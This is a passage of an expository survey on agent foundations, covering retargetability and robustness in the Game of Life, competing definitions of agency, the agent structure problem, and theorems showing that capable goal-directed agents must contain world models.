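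A grown tree is hard to redirect with a small change, but it was once a single cell, and it would have copied an edit made then into every later cell. Similarly, when a ball is crossing a ridge between two valleys, the slightest push can decide which one it rolls into. Retargetability therefore depends on the state a system is in as well as on how it works. The robot is unusual because someone can redirect it at almost any time, wherever the vase is.

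Flint's related measure, duality, is how clearly a system divides into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that gets optimized, as the robot and the vase do. The tree doesn't divide this way. Natural selection produced the tree, but it isn't the engine because it isn't part of the sealed cube of soil and air in which the tree grows. The tree's DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and a tiny change to it can disable a cell. Flint rejects it too, because damage to a few copies hardly affects the tree and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

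Krakovna and Kumar find duality and retargetability hard to tell apart, and define only retargetability. But a system can have duality without retargetability. For example, a toy robot with its route wired into its circuits is easy to distinguish from the vase it carries, but hard to retarget.

### Retargeting a pattern in Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, the definition of retargetability builds on that of robustness, which requires a pattern to reach its target set in every context:

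A pattern *p* is retargetable for a set of goals *G* if there is a set of contexts *C* such that, for every target set *P* in *G*, a slight change to *p* gives a pattern *p′* that is robust for *P* within *C*.

The same contexts have to work for every goal. Since *C* may be empty, every pattern meets the definition as worded, so what matters is how retargetable a pattern is. A pattern is more retargetable if it has more goals, more interesting goals, or a larger *C*, and less retargetable if the required changes are larger. Krakovna and Kumar suggest measuring a change by the number of cells it affects, the area it covers, or the length of the shortest program that describes it.

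Their first example is a glider gun at the center of the board. Each of the four goals is to have a glider in a particular quarter of the board. To switch goals, we rotate the gun. The contexts are still lifes that don't touch the gun or block its line of fire in any of the four positions. Rotating the gun is a small change if we measure it by description length, but a large one if we count cells, because it moves most of the gun's 36 live cells.

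A lone glider passes the same test with much smaller changes. Changing two cells is enough to send it down and to the left instead of down and to the right:

```
down and right    down and left

. O .             . O .
. . O             O . .
O O O             O O O
```

Changing four cells of the original glider sends it up and to the right, and changing six sends it up and to the left. By cell count, the glider is therefore more retargetable than the gun, although Krakovna and Kumar don't count it as an optimizing system. The gun has an advantage only in harsher contexts, because it sends another glider 30 generations later if something destroys the first.

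The other example is a Turing machine built from Life patterns, which reads an input from one tape and writes the answer on another. Each goal is for the output tape to hold the answer for a particular input. We switch goals by writing a different input, which is a small change by all three measures. The contexts are again still lifes that don't overlap the machine.

The number of goals this provides depends on what the machine computes. A machine that doubles numbers has a different goal for each input, but a machine that reports whether a number is even has only two goals, however many inputs it accepts.

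### Can a system be both robust and retargetable?

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that these two properties conflict. If a small change to a pattern gives it a new target, a context may be able to make that change during the run. The Turing machine, for example, isn't robust in contexts that alter its input. They leave open how much the two properties conflict.

The conflict is unavoidable if we consider the worst possible disturbances. Suppose a robot stores one bit of its destination in five places and follows the majority. Flipping any two copies has no effect, but flipping three sends the robot elsewhere. In general, if a system keeps its target after every possible change to *k* bits, no such change can retarget it. A grown tree is an extreme case, since the many copies of its genetic code protect it from damage and make it hard to retarget.

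The conflict almost disappears for typical disturbances. If the five copies are in a memory of 1,000 bits and three random bits flip, the chance that all three are copies of the destination is about 1 in 17 million. Someone who knows where the copies are still needs to flip only three bits.

The formal definition makes it even easier to have both properties. Retargeting means replacing *p* with *p′* before the run starts, and a context can't choose the cells that belong to the pattern. If a barrier kept every disturbance away from the Turing machine's input tape, a designer could still choose a new input before each run. Nobody has yet built an object in Life that survives a glider from any direction, so such a barrier may be very hard to make. But this weakness affects Life patterns with only one possible target just as much.

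A machine that has to accept new goals while running needs a way to let them in, but it could require a password. If the barrier opened only for one particular sequence of 100 gliders and gaps, a random sequence would have about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of opening it. The designer has to decide which contexts may change the target, and can still make the machine robust in the others.

### Learning, utility and search

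Retargetability isn't enough to make something an agent, since anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial. Researchers disagree about what else an agent needs.

In the review that called Flint's perturbation clause redundant, Kosoy distinguishes agents from other optimizing systems by their ability to learn. An agent can steer any of a class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Kosoy argues that if we ignore learning and worry about optimization in general, we will put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, although they need very different solutions.

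Success in many environments doesn't always show that a system has learned. Suppose the left lever opens the door in some rooms and the right lever opens it in others. A robot that tries one lever and remembers the result is learning, but a robot that pulls both levers every time gets through every door without learning. To tell them apart, we need a task in which no fixed routine succeeds in every room. For example, if the robot has to open the same door every day and two wrong pulls lock it permanently, a robot that always pulls both levers will lock it on the second day.

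Altair thinks agents differ from other optimizing systems mainly in needing a utility function to choose between gambles. Natural selection doesn't need one, because it consists only of random mutations and the deaths of some organisms. In the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that a system can act without deciding which gamble is better, for example by choosing between them at random.

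Another reader imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. We could describe those frequencies with something like a utility function, although the ball isn't choosing anything. Altair couldn't rule out describing gradient descent as maximizing expected utility, but had never needed such a description. This account excludes the ball only if it requires a system to use its utility function to choose, and finding a function that fits the system's behavior isn't enough to show that it does.

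Hubinger and colleagues require a system to search internally through possible outputs or plans before picking one. This requirement excludes the tree, the thermostat, the eater and Wentworth's one-step program.

Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control helps explain why these accounts differ. In selection, a process can generate options and compare them before committing to one, as a chess program does when it considers its next move. In control, a system acts on the only world it has and can't take an action back, as when a thermostat heats a room. The chess program also exercises control over the game when it plays the move it selected. Hubinger and colleagues look for selection inside the system, while Flint's definition covers control with or without selection. The square-root program is harder to classify because it adjusts a single estimate, as a controller would, but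 a bad estimate along the way has no consequences outside the computer.

### Does agent-like behavior require agent-like parts?

Filan wanted a definition based on how a system works, while Flint's definition depends on what the system does. The two definitions would largely coincide if anything that behaved like an agent had to contain the parts of one. The agent structure problem is the question of whether it must, and Flint's conjecture about AI-like patterns taking over a Life board is one version of it. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* explains why this matters for safety. A system that has behaved like an agent on tested inputs may not do so on others, but if it has the structure of an agent, its behavior should carry over.

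Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, starts from a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states. He hopes to prove that such a system very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposes that an agent's structure has three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of values for choosing among those results.

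Altair's plan is to run many possible programs in many environments, discard the programs that perform badly, and ask what the survivors have in common. The environments have to be varied, because if they are all mazes without loops, for example, a program that always follows the left wall will succeed every time. The plan also assumes a boundary between the program and its environment, an assumption Krakovna and Kumar had chosen Life to avoid.

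The standard counterexample is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. It can match any agent's behavior for a limited time without predicting, planning or valuing anything. But it has to be very large. With two possible observations at each step, there are about a billion sequences of length 30.

Altair therefore suggests limiting the length of the programs, while keeping the limit loose enough to allow at least one real agent. Altair hopes that as programs run for longer, perform closer to the ideal and get shorter, those that still qualify will be more agent-like. This isn't yet a theorem, because nobody has settled how to measure agent structure. Altair would be equally interested in a proof that the idea is false.

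Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, shows that a lookup table with *N* entries, all different and counting inputs and outputs separately, takes at least *N* log₂ *N* bits even with the best possible compression. A table of 1,000 inputs and their outputs has 2,000 entries, so it needs about 21,900 bits. If a shorter program gives all 1,000 correct outputs, it can't be such a table.

This applies only to tables that store their inputs. If the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 999 and each output is yes or no, a program can use the input as an address and store only the 1,000 answers, one bit each. Harwood's formula would require about 13,000 bits, even after allowing for repeated answers. Readers also pointed out that many real programs calculate something first and then look up the rest. Harwood accepts this but replies that a program too short to be a pure table must at least have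 captured something about the function.

A different way to exclude tables is to keep enlarging the environment. Cross (2026), in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, considers programs with a fixed, finite number of internal states. A table eventually runs out of entries and has to take a default action. As the environment grows, the table's total success therefore can't increase faster than that of a program that always takes the default action. If a program's success grows faster than this for every possible default action, the program can't be a table.

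Cross concludes that such a program must contain at least two distinct loops among its internal states. Strictly, one loop can be enough. A program that alternates between two actions with each new input symbol, whatever the symbol is, has a single loop through two states and isn't a finite table with a default. Cross acknowledges that this kind of structure is a long way from an agent.

### What reaching many goals implies about world models

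More is known about world models than about the other two parts. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who built the homeostat, published a theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the theorem shows only that the best regulator follows a deterministic rule. A regulator that took the same action in every state would count as a model by this standard.

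Their own theorem concerns an agent that accepts goals as inputs, so the agent is highly retargetable. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- There are at least two actions, and every state is reachable from every other.
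- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent is deterministic. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Let *t* be the true probability that a particular action leads from one state to another. By giving the agent different goals and observing its choices, we can calculate an estimate *e* such that

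|*e* − *t*| ≤ √(2*t*(1 − *t*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

The proof turns prediction into a series of bets. Suppose a lever works 35% of the time. We ask the agent to pull it 20 times, and its first action must bet on either at most *k* successes or more than *k*. More than *k* is the more likely result when *k* is 6 or less, but not when *k* is 7 or more. An agent that always picks the more likely result will switch its bet at 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 20, or 35%. A less capable agent may switch at a slightly different number, which is why the estimate has an error.

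If *t* is 0.5, *n* is 101 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. Raising *n* to 10,001 reduces it to about 0.007. With goals that long, even an agent with a *δ* of 0.9 reveals the probability to within about 0.02. The agent may know much less about rare events. For an outcome with a 1% chance, the bound at *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1 is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the chance itself, so the estimate could be zero.

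An agent whose goals concern only the next state doesn't need a world model in this sense. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, one cannot derive a useful bound on any single transition probability from its choices.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error in the extracted model was still low, and it fell at about the rate in the formula as the agent became able to handle longer goals well on average.

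It is important here that the agent can be given many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that the best policy for a single goal contains *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about its environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Describing a deterministic environment of this size takes about 432 bits, because each of the 100 combinations of state and action can lead to any of 20 states.

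None of this solves the agent structure problem. Richens and colleagues' theorem concerns information in the agent's choices, and they note that it doesn't show how the agent uses that information. A huge table listing an action for every history and goal could meet the theorem's assumptions, and we could extract the same world model from it. A size limit might exclude the table, but we would still have to prove that the remaining programs contain a model and use it for planning.

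*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later relaxed the assumptions, allowing the agent to act at random and to see its environment imperfectly, provided *δ* is below ½. At ½ the method fails, because an agent that settles every bet with a coin flip always gets at least half the best possible chance of success. For deterministic agents that can see the state, Cifuentes also shows that choices between just two sequences of subgoals are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

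The result holds even if the agent can't see anything. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. In the proof, the agent makes its bet and then moves at random until it has made enough attempts, with no penalty for taking a long time. It only needs to know which bet is better. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the environment.

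*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this problem by having the agent bet on future observations. Its results also require good performance only on average, and they show when an agent needs memory. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor indicates which of two doors at the far end has a 90% chance of containing food, while the other has a 10% chance. The agent can't see the sign from the far end. If it keeps no record of the sign, it finds food half the time on average, instead of 90% of the time. An agent that finds food more often than half the time must, at least sometimes, be in a different internal state depending on what the sign indicated.

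*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) brings this closer to Kosoy's idea of an agent. Earlier theorems assume someone tells the agent which task or environment it faces. Here the agent has only its own experience, so anything it has learned about the environment must be in its memory.

The tasks still determine what the agent has to remember. If both doors are always equally likely to contain food, an agent can forget the sign and do just as well. Nayebi ties each result to a particular set of tests because an agent can perform well without remembering a distinction that none of its tasks depends on.
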